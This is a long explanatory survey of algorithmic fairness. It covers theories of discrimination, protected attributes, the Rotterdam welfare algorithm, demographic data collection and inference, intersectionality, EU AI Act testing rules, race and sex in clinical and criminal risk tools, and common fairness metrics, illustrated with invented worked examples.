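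Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that drawing a distinction is wrong when the act expresses that some people have lower moral worth and the person doing it has the power to put them down. She calls this demeaning. Intentions and hurt feelings are not decisive. Seating pupils by surname demeans nobody, but a head teacher who seats them by race demeans people even if he only wants a pleasing pattern.

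The care-management tool is a hard case for Hellman's account. Its developers predicted cost and expressed no view of Black patients, yet sick Black patients missed out on care. Lippert-Rasmussen would say that this harm is what makes the tool wrong. Hellman has since argued for a further duty not to compound earlier injustice, which would apply to the tool if past injustice helps explain why Black patients cost less.

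None of these accounts matches any country's list of protected attributes. Immutability doesn't easily explain why religion is protected, salience leaves out genetic features, and a history of subordination doesn't explain why men can sue for sex discrimination. Khaitan's version is the most useful to an evaluator, because researchers can measure whether a group does worse in jobs, housing and health, and for how long. Someone must still judge how much disadvantage is enough to justify protection.

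A fifth idea, that decisions should use only relevant attributes, is nearly useless for decision tools. An employer with racist customers could show that race is relevant to sales. Wachter adds that learning systems are designed to find correlations, so almost any attribute can turn out to be relevant to something.

### Forbidding classification or opposing subordination

Lawyers who agree that race should be a protected attribute can still disagree about the purpose of protecting it. On the anticlassification view, decision-makers must not sort people by a protected attribute, whichever group benefits. On the antisubordination view, the law should stop practices that perpetuate a group's disadvantage, and doing so may sometimes require sorting people by a protected attribute.

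Supporters of anticlassification argue that people have a right to be judged as individuals, and that official racial categories prolong the divisions they are meant to heal. Anticlassification also gives courts a clear rule. Opponents reply that it treats a quota for Dalits and a ban on Dalits as the same kind of act, and that it barely addresses neutral rules that do the same harm as an open ban.

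US courts have moved towards anticlassification. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, and in 2025 it held that a worker from a majority group does not need extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim. India's reservations rest on the opposite view. Many statutes combine the two views. The Equality Act protects men as well as women, but it allows an employer to favour disabled applicants over non-disabled ones. The US age law lets an employer prefer a worker of 60 to one of 45 but not the reverse.

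The dispute affects how an evaluator interprets a result. In the hypothetical benefits office, the tool flagged honest claimants in group B far more often than those in group A. If the tool never used group membership, someone who opposes only classification would find little to object to. Someone who opposes subordination would consider the gap more serious if group B were migrants whom officials have wrongly suspected for decades than if it were retired landlords, because it would add to the migrants' existing disadvantage.

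Even ignoring an attribute can mean either leaving out the attribute alone or also removing its effects on other variables. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, give the example of ethnicity and reoffending. If ethnicity affects schooling and schooling affects reoffending, a society may decide to take responsibility for those effects and keep them out of the decision too. The right prediction would then be the one for a fictitious world in which ethnicity had no effects. Choosing which effects to remove is a normative decision, as is choosing to favour a group.

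### Groups that an algorithm invents

All of these accounts assume groups that people recognise, but decision tools can create others. Wachter cites a report that job applicants did better if they applied through the Chrome browser rather than one that came with the computer, and notes that Dutch insurers have charged more for flats with certain combinations of numbers and letters in their address, such as 4A. Other tools may group people by mouse movements or the arrangement of pixels in a photograph.

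An evaluator should first check whether such a group overlaps with a protected one. If 60% of applicants over 50 use the default browser but only 30% of younger applicants do, a penalty for using that browser affects older applicants at twice the rate, and existing law on age discrimination may apply. Wachter is interested in cases without this overlap.

Suppose default-browser users are a random mix of people. They do not qualify for protection on grounds of immutability, since anyone can install Chrome in a minute. They are not socially salient and have no history of subordination. Rejecting them does not demean them, because people do not look down on someone for using Safari. They might eventually qualify under Khaitan's test if many employers bought the same tool and shut the same people out of work for years. But the developer may retrain the tool next month, and the group would then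 dissolve before anyone could show a lasting disadvantage.

European courts are unlikely to fill the gap by creating new protected grounds, such as one for browser users. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2006 that sickness is not in itself a protected ground, and in 2014 that obesity is protected only where it amounts to a disability. In 2016 it rejected a claim from David Parris, whose partner did not qualify for a survivor's pension because the two men had not formed a civil partnership before Parris turned 60, although Irish law had not allowed them to. The court refused to recognise a combined ground of age and sexual orientation where neither ground succeeded alone.

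Wachter's proposal is to extend the idea of immutability. She argues that discrimination law ultimately protects people's ability to plan their lives and get access to jobs, credit and education. A characteristic that they cannot in practice control defeats those plans, whatever its origin. She calls this artificial immutability and gives five sources of it, most of which apply to the browser:

- **Opacity:** the employer doesn't tell applicants that the browser matters.
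- **Vagueness:** the employer mentions "technical data" but not which data or how much weight they have.
- **Instability:** the preferred browser can change when the developer retrains the tool.
- **Involuntariness and invisibility:** the website records the browser without asking.
- **Lack of a social concept:** people have no word for the group. This applies to shared mouse movements more than to Chrome users.

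Disclosure alone would not always help, since an applicant who learns that software is tracking her eyes still can't control how they move. Wachter does not claim that every use of such a characteristic is wrong, but she wants decision-makers to show in advance that the data are an acceptable basis for an inference and that the inference is relevant and accurate. She also wants people to be able to challenge the inference afterwards.

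The proposal identifies a real harm, but it may cover too much. Almost every applicant whom a complex model rejects lacks control over some of the inputs, so protection against artificial immutability comes close to a general right to a reasonable decision. Wachter herself notes that private companies generally have no duty to decide rationally. If the employer in the browser example disclosed its rule, every applicant would install Chrome and the signal would become worthless, so the employer has a reason to keep the rule secret.

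Regoli and colleagues suggest a simpler approach for sensitive areas such as recruitment, which is to list the attributes a tool may use instead of those it may not. California does something similar for car insurance, where a 1988 ballot measure requires insurers to give most weight to driving record, mileage and experience and lets the regulator approve other factors. With such a list, nobody has to decide whether users of a particular browser deserve protection, but society accepts whatever disparities the permitted attributes produce.

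### Which attributes researchers test

Researchers do not always test for fairness on the attributes that the law protects. *Lazy Data Practices* examined 36 tabular datasets that appeared in 142 research articles on fair classification. No dataset recorded religion, belief or opinion, although all eight legal sources protect religion. Three datasets had information on disability or health, but no researcher used it as a protected attribute. Socio-economic information was more common, but researchers usually left it out of their fairness tests. Even when researchers tested race, they could omit or merge small groups. Of the 59 papers that used the COMPAS data and described how they handled race, 53 reduced it to two groups.

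Privacy law partly explains why researchers treat some attributes as protected and not others. The EU's data protection regulation restricts the use of data on religion and health, and US law limits what employers may ask about disability. Privacy law explains less about poverty, because datasets often already included data on it. The paper suggests that researchers tend to treat wealth as something to predict or as an ordinary input. For example, the usual task with Adult, the most popular dataset, is to predict income. The paper also suggests that many people see poverty as a matter of merit.

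The articles date from 2021 or earlier, but a smaller check of papers from 2023 found mostly the same practices. The study covers published research, not companies' internal tests. The paper acknowledges that its list of attributes is incomplete, and the list omits caste.

### American categories in India

An evaluator who used a standard US audit in India could find no gaps by sex or race and miss that a hiring tool was rejecting Dalits. Surnames and home villages can act as proxies for caste.

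Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities. They argue that much of the standard fairness toolkit rests on American assumptions. Its legal vocabulary comes from US civil rights law. The Fitzpatrick scale, which researchers use to compare results by skin type, was designed to classify sensitivity to ultraviolet light. Of 138 papers at the field's main conference in 2019 and 2020, only one, a study of predictive policing in New Delhi, examined a country outside the West in depth.

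Changing the list of groups would not be enough. Sambasivan and colleagues report that half of India's population had no internet access, and that models fit middle-class men best because these men produce the most data. Reservations also complicate the comparison of selection rates. A US audit might treat a higher rate for one group as a warning sign, but an Indian university must sometimes select groups at different rates to meet its reservation quota.

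The study's evidence is mostly testimony from experts whom the researchers chose for their work with disadvantaged groups. It establishes that the usual categories miss important divisions in India. It does not establish how often tools deployed there discriminate by caste, which few outsiders have had the access to find out.

Lists of protected attributes can also change when people migrate. Seattle banned caste discrimination in 2023, but California's governor vetoed a similar state bill later that year. The UK Parliament voted in 2013 to require ministers to add caste to the definition of race, but in 2018 the government decided to leave the question to the courts.

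### Rotterdam's welfare algorithm

Rotterdam used a decision tool between 2017 and 2021 to pick welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. The tool gave each of about 30,000 recipients a score based on 315 inputs, and each year the city investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores. Some investigators visited people's homes and reportedly counted the toothbrushes.

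Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, which outsiders almost never manage to do. Its journalists made copies of the training data, changed one characteristic for everybody, and compared the scores. People were about 2.2 times as likely to score above the high-risk cut-off with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. Women were 1.25 times as likely to score above it as men with otherwise identical records. When they changed several characteristics at once, an invented migrant mother was more than five times as likely to score above the cut-off as an invented single Dutch man.

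Language is not a protected ground in Dutch equality law, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination by origin, and therefore by race. Rotterdam eventually agreed that its language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) studied the categories themselves by examining the city's published list of inputs alongside the history of Dutch welfare. Some of the inputs are listed below, with their importance to the model scaled so that the most important input scores 100.

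| Input | Importance | Removed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100.00 | No |
| Days since the city set a language requirement | 15.15 | Yes |
| Days excused from job-seeking for medical reasons | 13.82 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.44 | No |
| Mother's age at the birth of her oldest child | 11.17 | No |
| Number of children | 10.85 | No |
| Being a woman | 9.90 | Yes |

The city removed the inputs on sex, health and language, which a reviewer with a list of protected attributes would probably notice, but kept those on children and relationships. Van Schie and colleagues argue that the remaining inputs also have a history. Dutch welfare policy long assumed a family with a male breadwinner, and officials judged mothers who did not fit that model. In the 1970s, publicly funded research on families from Suriname and the Antilles linked Black kinship, single motherhood and reliance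 on welfare. Van Schie and colleagues see the algorithm's high-risk profile, a migrant woman who had children young, as a continuation of those ideas.

The historical parallel is a persuasive reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove where the model's patterns came from. The training data contained the results of past investigations, some of which began with anonymous tips or targeted particular groups, so old suspicions could have entered the model through those results. The data also included only 52 people under 27, far too few for the model to learn much about young claimants. Lighthouse Reports could not test whether the high scores matched actual rule-breaking, because the city withheld the outcomes.

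Van Schie and colleagues recommend that officials do this kind of reading before they launch a tool, when there are no results to test. Officials would go through the inputs and ask which groups the same office has wrongly suspected in the past. This takes little effort and could have raised questions about the childbirth input years earlier. It cannot replace numerical tests, because an input's importance shows how much the model relies on it but not whether it raises or lowers a person's score.

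## Recording a protected attribute and using it as an input

To compare a tool's results between groups, an evaluator needs a record of each person's protected attribute. A developer can also give the tool that attribute as an input. These uses are separate. For example, a bank could record its customers' ethnicity for testing without giving it to its lending software. Rules written to stop tools from using race often also make it hard to test whether their results differ by race.

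### Asking people, labelling them or guessing

Asking people is the obvious way to find out their ethnicity or religion. Andrus and Villeneuve argue in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that self-report probably gives the most accurate labels and leaves people with the most control over their data. It also leaves the most records incomplete, because many people won't share such details unless they see a good reason to.

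An organisation can instead have someone else label people from photographs or files. Many official records contain such labels. Funeral directors usually fill in the race on US death certificates, and Elizabeth Arias and colleagues found in 2016 that about 40% of people who had called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native in surveys had a different race on the certificate. Death rates for that group therefore look lower than they are.

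An observer's label can still be the right one for some tests. If a host turns away a guest because he thinks she is Black, the relevant attribute is her perceived race. Airbnb tests for this by having an outside organisation label guests from their names and profile photos. Airbnb reported that in 2021 guests perceived as White succeeded in 94.1% of their attempts to book and guests perceived as Black in 91.4%.

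The cheapest method is to guess from other data. US lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race on a car loan, though they must ask on a mortgage, so regulators have inferred it from names and addresses. They used this approach in a 2013 case against the car lender Ally, which paid $98 million. The usual technique, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two census figures:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

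Suppose a city has only Black and White residents, and 60% of people with a certain surname are Black. An applicant with that name lives in an area that is home to 1 in 1,000 of the city's Black residents and 4 in 1,000 of its White residents. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for White. The probability that the applicant is Black is 0.6 / 2.2, or 27%. (The formula assumes that, within each group, surname says nothing about where a person lives.)

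Wrong guesses about people's groups can shrink or widen a measured gap. The invented benefits office flags 20% of the 1,000 people in group A and 40% of the 1,000 in group B. If the software assigns a random fifth of each group to the other group, the measured rates are 24% and 36%, and the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12. If the software's only mistake is instead assigning 200 members of group B to group A because they live in richer, mixed areas, and the office flags 20 of those 200, the measured rates are about 18% and 47.5%, and the gap grows to about 29 points.

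Jiahao Chen and colleagues studied these errors in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019). An evaluator can avoid all-or-nothing labels by counting the applicant above as 27% Black and 73% White. But this method is also biased if Black and White applicants with the same surname and area get different results, which is what an auditor is looking for.

### People who don't answer

Missing answers distort fairness measurements most when they are related to the tool's decisions. Suppose the benefits office asks applicants for their group after it has told them about any check on their claim. In group A, 80% answer whether or not they have a flag. In group B, 80% of those without a flag answer, but only 40% of those with one do, because they suspect that the question is connected to the check. The office has answers from 160 flagged and 480 unflagged members of group B, so it measures a selection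 rate of 25% instead of 40%. The measured gap between the groups is then 5 points, although the true gap is 20. Since 72% of all applicants answered, someone who checked only the overall response rate would see little cause for concern.

Asking before any decision would prevent this particular problem. It would not persuade people who distrust the office in general to answer, and no statistical correction can recover their answers without an assumption about who they are. Even a direct request from a national agency can fail. Andrus and Villeneuve report that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for Covid-19 symptoms, but most local and state data did not include it. Missing race data also complicated an outside audit of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants.

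### Merging and splitting categories

Even when people's answers are accurate, the fairness verdict can depend on how those answers are grouped into categories. Until recently, US federal statistics counted people of Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) origin as White. The invented results below, for a lender in a city with a large Arab American population, show each group's approval rate divided by the White rate.

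| Applicants | Number | Approval rate | Ratio if MENA counts as White | Ratio if MENA is separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, not MENA | 4,000 | 70% | Comparator (66% with MENA) | Comparator (70%) |
| MENA | 1,000 | 50% | Hidden in comparator | 0.71 |
| Black | 1,000 | 54% | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Under the old categories, the lender passes the four-fifths rule. Once MENA applicants have their own category, their low approval rate becomes visible. The lender also fails the rule for Black applicants, although their loans and classification have not changed.

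Researchers routinely make these choices and seldom explain them. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* found eight ways of handling race in papers on the COMPAS data. Of the 59 papers that gave enough detail, 38 discarded some groups, 20 merged some, and one kept the full data. Some researchers also use attributes that their data doesn't record. Ten of 22 papers on a popular German credit dataset reported extracting applicants' sex from a column that doesn't contain enough information to determine it.

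The same study looked at nine papers that used a Portuguese bank's marketing data. Together, the papers used seven combinations of dataset version, protected attribute and coding, including three ways of dividing customers into two age groups. The researchers trained 13 models under each combination and ranked them by predictive performance and by fairness. The average correlation between combinations was 0.75 for the performance rankings but 0.04 for the fairness rankings, so a model's fairness rank under one combination barely predicted its rank under another. Some of this is unsurprising, since a model can treat age groups evenly and still treat married people badly. But a reader who knows only that a paper used "the Bank dataset" can't tell which combination its fairness results apply to.

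The US government is changing its race and ethnicity categories. The 1997 federal standard had one question on Hispanic ethnicity and another on race, and Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* explains that Hispanic and Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) respondents regularly ticked "some other race". In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget combined the questions into one, let people choose several answers, and separated MENA from White (OMB, 2024). There are now seven minimum categories: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic, MENA, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. OMB's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* describes them as "socio-political constructs" and not an attempt to define race biologically.

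Agencies have been slow to switch. OMB (2026) gave them until March 2027 to submit their plans, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the deadline for updating federal data collections has moved to September 2029. Until then, evaluators will find both sets of categories in American records, and they can't identify the MENA people in an old "White" column.

The Trump administration may also reverse the change. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that the administration is reconsidering the 2024 standard and has proposed that the 2030 census not ask about race or ethnicity. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), officials argue that the census "should be colorblind". The proposal would cut off new data for the surname-and-address method, which depends on census counts of where people of each race and ethnicity live.

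### Combinations of attributes

A tool can treat men and women equally, and Black and White people equally, while treating Black women badly. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of four groups and invites 60 Black men, 40 Black women, 40 White men and 60 White women to interview. The selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex, so the employer would see the gap only by comparing all four groups.

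Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who introduced the term intersectionality in 1989, used a similar lawsuit against General Motors as an example. Black women had lost their jobs in layoffs based on seniority, which they lacked because they had been unable to get those jobs in earlier years. The court would not let them combine race and sex in a single claim, and the company could point to its hiring of White women as evidence that it did not discriminate by sex.

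In practice, the groups quickly become too small to compare reliably. Seven race categories, two sexes, five age bands and a yes-or-no question on disability make 140 combinations, so an audit of 7,000 people would have an average of 50 in each. If a tool's true selection rate is 20% for every group, a group of 50 has a 19% probability of falling below four-fifths of that rate by chance alone. Across 140 groups of that size, the auditor should expect about 27 false alarms.

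Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, replaces the fixed threshold with a statistical test that adapts to group size, using a standard large-sample test for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones. The method also identifies a "no-power zone", in which a group is too small for the data to establish a disparity of a given size. With 50 people in each of two groups and a selection rate of 20% in one, the gap must be roughly 25 percentage points for a conventional test to detect it four times out of five. With 5,000 in each, a gap of a little over two points is enough.

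Finding no significant gap in a group of 50 is therefore weak evidence of fairness. Folding such groups into "other" hides their results without making them any more certain. In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) suggest a more informative approach for tools that predict a number, such as a student's future grades. The tool gives a range instead of a single figure, and the developer adjusts the ranges so that the true result falls inside, say, 90% of the time in every group. A group with little data gets wider ranges, so the person making the decision can see that the predictions are less certain, and the developer has a reason to collect more data. The developer has to know which group each person belongs to in order to adjust the ranges this way.

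### The case for and against collecting the data

Without records of race or disability, a regulator cannot directly prove that a tool disadvantages one group, and a company cannot directly check for this before people complain. Andrus and Villeneuve describe a familiar cycle in which an organisation launches a tool, individuals expose discrimination, and the organisation hurriedly redesigns the tool. A company may even prefer not to know, because a disparity it knows about and hasn't fixed is a legal liability.

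The strongest objection is that the organisation may not remain trustworthy. Dutch population registers recorded religion for ordinary administrative purposes before the Second World War, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. The US Census Bureau supplied data in 1942 that helped the army round up Japanese Americans. Andrus and Villeneuve add less dramatic risks, such as leaks, labels that people would reject, and data collected for fairness being used for surveillance. They also point out that the people in the data rarely get to decide what counts as unfair treatment.

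Countries differ on whether organisations may record protected attributes. British data protection law specifically allows them to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may not rest on ethnic or racial origin, though researchers can use facts such as a parent's birthplace. The British approach lets auditors ask more direct questions, but it also leaves residents more exposed if a database is stolen or repurposed. For a tool that decides who gets benefits or medical care, the case for some collection seems stronger, because an untested tool is already harming people who can't easily see it. An organisation can reduce the risk by testing the tool on a voluntary sample and keeping the answers away from staff who make decisions.

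### What EU law allows

The EU's data protection regulation prohibits using data on race, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other "special categories" unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not among them, so evaluators can test for disparities by sex or age under the ordinary rules. Guessing ethnicity from surnames probably does not avoid the prohibition, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data count as sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive attribute only indirectly.

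The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, originally limited its exception for bias testing to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them or have them developed. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring, credit and public benefits. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that clause, Article 10(5), with a broader one, Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems (deployers) and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A city that buys a welfare tool can now rely on the exception, which was previously available only to the supplier.

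The processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and the organisation has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access, and only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
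- It does not transfer the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The European Commission had proposed the looser word "necessary". According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), both the Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on the stricter standard. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had also recommended it.

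Two of the conditions could make testing harder. The ban on access by other parties, read literally, stops a city from giving the data to a university or an independent auditor. Under the deletion rule, an organisation may have to collect the data again to check whether a correction lasted.

For deployers, and for AI systems outside the high-risk category, the article gives permission but creates no duty to test. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but the same amendment postponed this duty to December 2027 for stand-alone tools, such as those used in hiring, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Separate changes to the data protection regulation are still under negotiation. *Digitaler Omnibus*, the German news site netzpolitik.org's coverage of the proposals, reports that EU governments agreed on their position in October 2026.

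### Why deleting an attribute doesn't remove its influence

Many organisations respond to these difficulties by withholding the attribute from the tool. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, or blindness. It prevents the tool from applying an explicit rule about the group, but the tool can often reconstruct much of the information from proxy variables.

In another invented benefits office, staff have refused 10% of requests from group A and 30% of those from group B. Most of group B lives in the south of the city.

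| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People in group A | 800 | 200 |
| People in group B | 200 | 800 |
| Past refusals, group A | 80 | 20 |
| Past refusals, group B | 60 | 240 |
| Score from a tool that sees only the district | 14% | 26% |

A tool with group membership as an input would give everyone in group A a score of 10% and everyone in group B a score of 30%. With a threshold of 20%, it would flag all of group B and nobody in group A. After the office deletes the group field, the tool uses the district instead. It flags everyone in the south, which means 80% of group B and 20% of group A. The gap between the groups falls from 100 percentage points to 60, but 200 members of group A are now flagged because of where they live. Adding more inputs, such as surname, school and first language, would let the tool separate the groups more precisely and bring its results closer to those it would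 give with the group field.

The office could delete the district too, but then the tool would give everyone the same score. Real proxies are harder to give up because they often also carry useful information. The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, which announces a talk by a specialist from Britain's equality regulator, gives the example of job advertisements. Employers on social media can choose an audience by current employer, education or group membership. Targeting by these seemingly neutral attributes can steer women towards care and administrative jobs and men towards better-paid technical ones. But an employer advertising a nursing post has good reason to look for people with nursing degrees.

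Ferrara describes a way to check whether a supposedly blind tool is relying on proxies. The auditor calculates how much each input raised or lowered each person's score, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the tool is reaching its decisions differently for different groups. This test can reveal biases that cancel out in the final selection rates. But it is a demanding standard, because if two groups have different incomes, nearly any tool that uses income will fail, including one that most people would accept.

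### Race in kidney and lung equations

Some developers have used race as an input because they believed it made predictions more accurate. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product from muscle, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. In the studies behind an equation published in 2009, Black participants' measured kidney function was better than that of others with the same creatinine, age and sex. The equation therefore multiplied its estimate by 1.159 for Black patients.

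That could delay treatment. US patients can begin to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated function falls to 20. With the same blood test result, a White patient with an estimate of 19 qualified, while a Black patient was given an estimate of 22 and had to wait until his kidneys got worse. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race. The transplant network later told hospitals to recalculate waiting times, and by March 2024 more than 14,000 Black patients had been credited with an average of about two years of waiting time.

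Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, compared several versions with direct measurements of kidney function. The figures are median errors in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
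| 2021 equation, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the term alone would have created a large error for Black patients, so the researchers refitted the whole equation. The new version still has a larger gap between the groups' errors than the old one (7.5 against 3.2), but in the opposite direction. Overestimating kidney function can delay a referral or a transplant. Underestimating it can lead a doctor to withhold a drug, lower a chemotherapy dose, or turn down a healthy person who wants to donate a kidney.

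The economist Charles Manski makes the best case for keeping race in such equations. If a patient's race helps to predict an illness, a doctor who ignores it will, on average, make worse decisions for patients of every race. For example, Romano and colleagues note that Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited disorder, is about 100 times more common in infants of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry than in non-Jewish infants. Screening programmes aimed at Jewish communities from the 1970s onwards reduced affected births by around 90%. A programme that ignored ancestry would have had to test far more people to find each carrier.

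Opponents reply that race is a crude proxy for the traits that actually differ. A single multiplier treats a person with one Black grandparent and a recent immigrant from Nigeria identically if they tick the same box, and the old explanation that Black people have more muscle had little evidence. Doctors should measure the real cause where they can. A genetic test for Tay-Sachs is more informative than knowing someone's ancestry. For kidney function, Inker and colleagues found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, gave race-free estimates that were more accurate and differed less between races. That seems the better answer wherever the test is available and affordable, though Manski's argument is stronger where it isn't.

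(The 2021 equation still uses age and sex. Few doctors objected to those, perhaps because sex is more closely connected to muscle mass, although it raises its own problem for transgender patients.)

Removing race from the equations used to interpret lung tests can both help and hurt people in the same group. Doctors compare the air a patient can blow out with the amount expected for a person of the same age, height and sex. The equations in common use from 2012 also set a lower expected amount for Black people, so a result that counted as impaired for a White patient could count as normal for a Black one. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended equations that don't use race.

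In 2024, James Diao and colleagues estimated that the switch could change whether 12.5 million people in the United States count as having impaired breathing. Diagnoses of one broad type of impairment would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Yearly disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans. But the same new result that would entitle a veteran to compensation could keep a Black applicant from being hired by a fire department. The old and new equations were about equally good at predicting symptoms, hospital use and death, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer either one.

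### Sex in reoffending scores

Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a tool that ignores sex will tend to overstate women's risk. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel reported in 2018 that, in the COMPAS data from Florida, women with a score of seven out of ten reoffended less than half the time, compared with more than 60% of the time for men with the same score. A judge who treats women and men with the same score alike may jail women who are less likely to reoffend than men he releases.

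Including sex as an input raises men's risk scores relatively little. Suppose 80 men and 20 women have the same record, and 62% of the men and 48% of the women go on to reoffend. A tool without sex as an input gives all of them a score of 59%. Adding it raises the men's scores by about three points and lowers the women's by about eleven. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's challenge to the use of his sex in COMPAS at sentencing. The court held that using gender made the assessment more accurate.

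The law professor Sonja Starr argues that this is still wrong, because a man can't do anything about being male and the state should punish him for what he has done, not for how often other men reoffend. American courts have sometimes rejected accurate statistics for a similar reason. Oklahoma once let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended the law by pointing out that police had arrested 2% of young men and only 0.18% of young women for drunk driving. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1976.

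If race improved the predictions, the argument from accuracy would also justify using race, which almost nobody proposes. Defenders of sex as an input therefore need a further reason to treat the two differently, such as the danger that using race would add to a long history of unjust imprisonment. They also have to rule out the possibility that police are less likely to arrest women for the same behaviour, in which case arrest records would overstate the difference between the sexes. Still, opponents should acknowledge that a score that ignores sex will keep some women in jail on an estimate that everybody involved knows is too high.

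### Difference awareness in language models

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, have also tended to treat blindness to protected attributes as the safe default. This can produce absurd results. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to create pictures of people after it had depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang and colleagues tested whether models can tell when a difference between groups is relevant. They wrote 16,000 questions covering eight kinds of situation and gave them to ten models. Some questions have a factual answer. For instance, the US military draft applies only to men, so a model that gives the same answer for men and women is wrong. Others ask for a value judgement, such as whether calling Muslims terrorists is more harmful than calling girls terrorists. The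 researchers separate both kinds from tests of association, such as whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman, because developers need a different remedy for each.

They used two measures. Difference awareness, which works like the true positive rate, is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model makes the right one. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on it. Contextual awareness, which works like precision, is the share of the model's distinctions that it was right to make, so a model that sees differences everywhere does badly.

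Models that did well on older fairness tests could do poorly on tests of difference awareness. Standard methods of reducing bias, such as instructing a model to avoid prejudice, sometimes made difference awareness worse. A developer who relied on the older tests could therefore mistake a model's failure to distinguish between groups for an improvement.

The best argument for blindness is that a developer can't check every conversation. A model that has learned to distinguish between groups may do so where it shouldn't, and a stereotype in a job reference probably does more harm than an evasive answer about military service. The measure of contextual awareness covers this risk only in the situations it tests. Another problem is that the answers to the questions about values depend on a view of which groups are vulnerable. The researchers acknowledge this, but a developer who trains a model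 to score well on these questions adopts their judgements, which people in a country with different social divisions may have good reason to reject.

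## The main fairness metrics and what each compares

Most fairness metrics are easy to calculate once an evaluator has each person's group, the tool's decision and the true outcome, but their names are more confusing. The same metric may be called demographic parity, statistical parity or group fairness, and Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*.

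For each claimant in the invented benefits office, G is the group (A or B). Y is 1 if the claim has an error and 0 if it doesn't. D is 1 if the tool flags the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The vertical bar means "given", so P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0, G = B) is the probability that the tool flags someone in group B whose claim has no error. Each metric in the table requires a probability to be the same in both groups.

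| Metric | Probability that must be equal | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(D = 1 ∣ G) | 200/1,000 = 20% | 400/1,000 = 40% | Fail |
| Equal opportunity | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G) | 120/200 = 60% | 240/400 = 60% | Pass |
| Predictive equality | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0, G) | 80/800 = 10% | 160/600 = 26.7% | Fail |
| Equalized odds | Both of the two above | 60% and 10% | 60% and 26.7% | Fail |
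| Equal precision (predictive parity) | P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, G) | 120/200 = 60% | 240/400 = 60% | Pass |

### Equal selection rates

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. It reflects the view that groups have an equal claim to a benefit, or should bear an equal share of a burden, regardless of differences in their records. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) recommends metrics of this kind to people who believe that the groups' true base rates are the same, or who attribute a difference to past discrimination and want to make up for it.

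The formula for demographic parity does not include Y, so an evaluator can test for it without knowing which claims had errors. This is useful where outcome records are poor, but Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that it also allows a perfect tool to fail. In the benefits office, a tool that flagged only the claims with errors, and all of them, would flag 20% of group A and 40% of group B, the same rates that fail in the table.

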